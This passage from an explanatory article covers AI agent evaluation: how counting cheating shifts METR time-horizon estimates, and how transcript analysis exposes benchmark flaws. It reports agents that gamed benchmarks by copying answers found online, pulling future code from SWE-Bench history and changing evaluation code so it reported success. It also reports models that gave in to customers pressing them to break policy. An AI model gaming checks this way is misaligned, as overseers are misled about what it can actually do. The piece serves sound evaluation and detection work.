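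The same runs can produce different scores depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 runs honestly, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the cheating runs are excluded.

Time horizons magnify such differences. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and about a day, and a model's time horizon is the estimated task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If cheating keeps the rate above 50% on even the longest tasks, the estimate will be longer than any task METR tested. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it falls outside the range where METR considers its test reliable.

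The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, isn't a safe estimate of what Sol can do without cheating either. It could be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had not cheated, or too high, because METR may have missed some cheating. The Decoder reports that METR regards none of the values as reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation.

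Closing the loophole and running the tasks again would give a better estimate. METR's 2024 guidelines allow this for what they call spurious successes, but on a stricter condition than for spurious failures. The evaluator must show that a clear bug made the task differ from its specification, or that people find the task significantly easier than before. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a model to look less dangerous could dismiss its successes one by one.

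### Other shortcuts, and code that passes its tests

Agents have also cheated on tasks other than METR's. AISI published its own findings on cheating in July 2026, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several organizations. Agents meant to answer questions by searching the web found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, some agents found the future version of the code in the project's stored history. Others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

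These agents did show some ability, since finding a hidden solution can take skill, but not the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. A stronger prompt could also make such shortcuts more common. For example, an instruction to pass the tests by any means might raise the score without improving the repairs.

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its score can overstate how useful its solutions are for some purposes. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues (2026) found that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-Bench solutions that passed the tests rather than merge them into the project's main code. The tests check how the program behaves, but maintainers may also reject code that is hard to read, ignores the project's style or would be difficult to maintain.

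The pass rate therefore overstates the share of acceptable repairs, although it is an accurate count of those that pass the tests. The merge rate may understate what the models could do with a better procedure. Human contributors often revise their code after a maintainer's comments, and an agent that knew the project's conventions might avoid some objections. An evaluator could test whether knowing the conventions helps by adding them to the prompt and asking maintainers to judge repairs from both the original and expanded prompts, without telling them which prompt produced each repair.

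### Transcripts beside scores

A pass rate can't show which runs involved a shortcut, a broken tool or a good repair in an unacceptable style. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says average pass rates are useful but can hide important differences in what agents did. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a credible evaluation must include log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's instructions, actions, results and final grading.

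Evaluators can find underestimates as well as cheating in the logs. In one cybersecurity test, installing missing software packages improved performance by 10%. On another benchmark, a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict grading on a third understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. A stronger prompt would not have corrected either grading error.

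Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They found flaws in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the grader marked correct actions as wrong because of a data-type error. On average, the 13 agents tested succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of tasks in the full benchmark and 40.0% of the tasks without flaws.

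The two averages imply that agents had succeeded consistently on only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks, so removing those tasks was enough to almost double the score. The agents and their prompts did not change, although Kirgis and colleagues say that the benchmark "under-elicited" the agents' capability. The search also began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the researchers may have been more suspicious of a difficult but valid task than of an easy one. However, they checked each task by hand, and a separate team at Amazon flagged 20 of the same 25, along with four others.

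The logs also showed that the benchmark's success rate can overstate how well an agent would perform in use. Some simulated customers pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers often argue would get much worse results from GPT-4 Turbo than its success rate suggests.

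Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make this work unnecessary, because designers can't anticipate every shortcut a capable agent will find. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that when users discovered the loophole in SWE-Bench's stored history, they could go back through the published logs to see how it had affected the leaderboard.

A harder objection is that logs are too long for people to read, so evaluators need language models to judge them, and those judges make mistakes. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as flawed, including 12 that the researchers considered sound. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that an evaluator can learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. They still recommend that people check a sample of the judge's labels, preferably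 on transcripts that weren't used to write its instructions.

They also recommend counting each behaviour separately in successful and failed runs. If all the cheating occurs in failed runs, it hasn't inflated the score. Suppose a stronger prompt raises an agent's successes from 40 to 55 out of 100, and the transcripts show that the agent copied a stored solution in 2 of the 40 successes and 12 of the 55. Excluding those runs, successes rise from 38 to 43, a gain of 5 instead of 15. The evaluator can then remove the stored solutions and rerun those tasks under both prompts to see how many the agent can solve itself.
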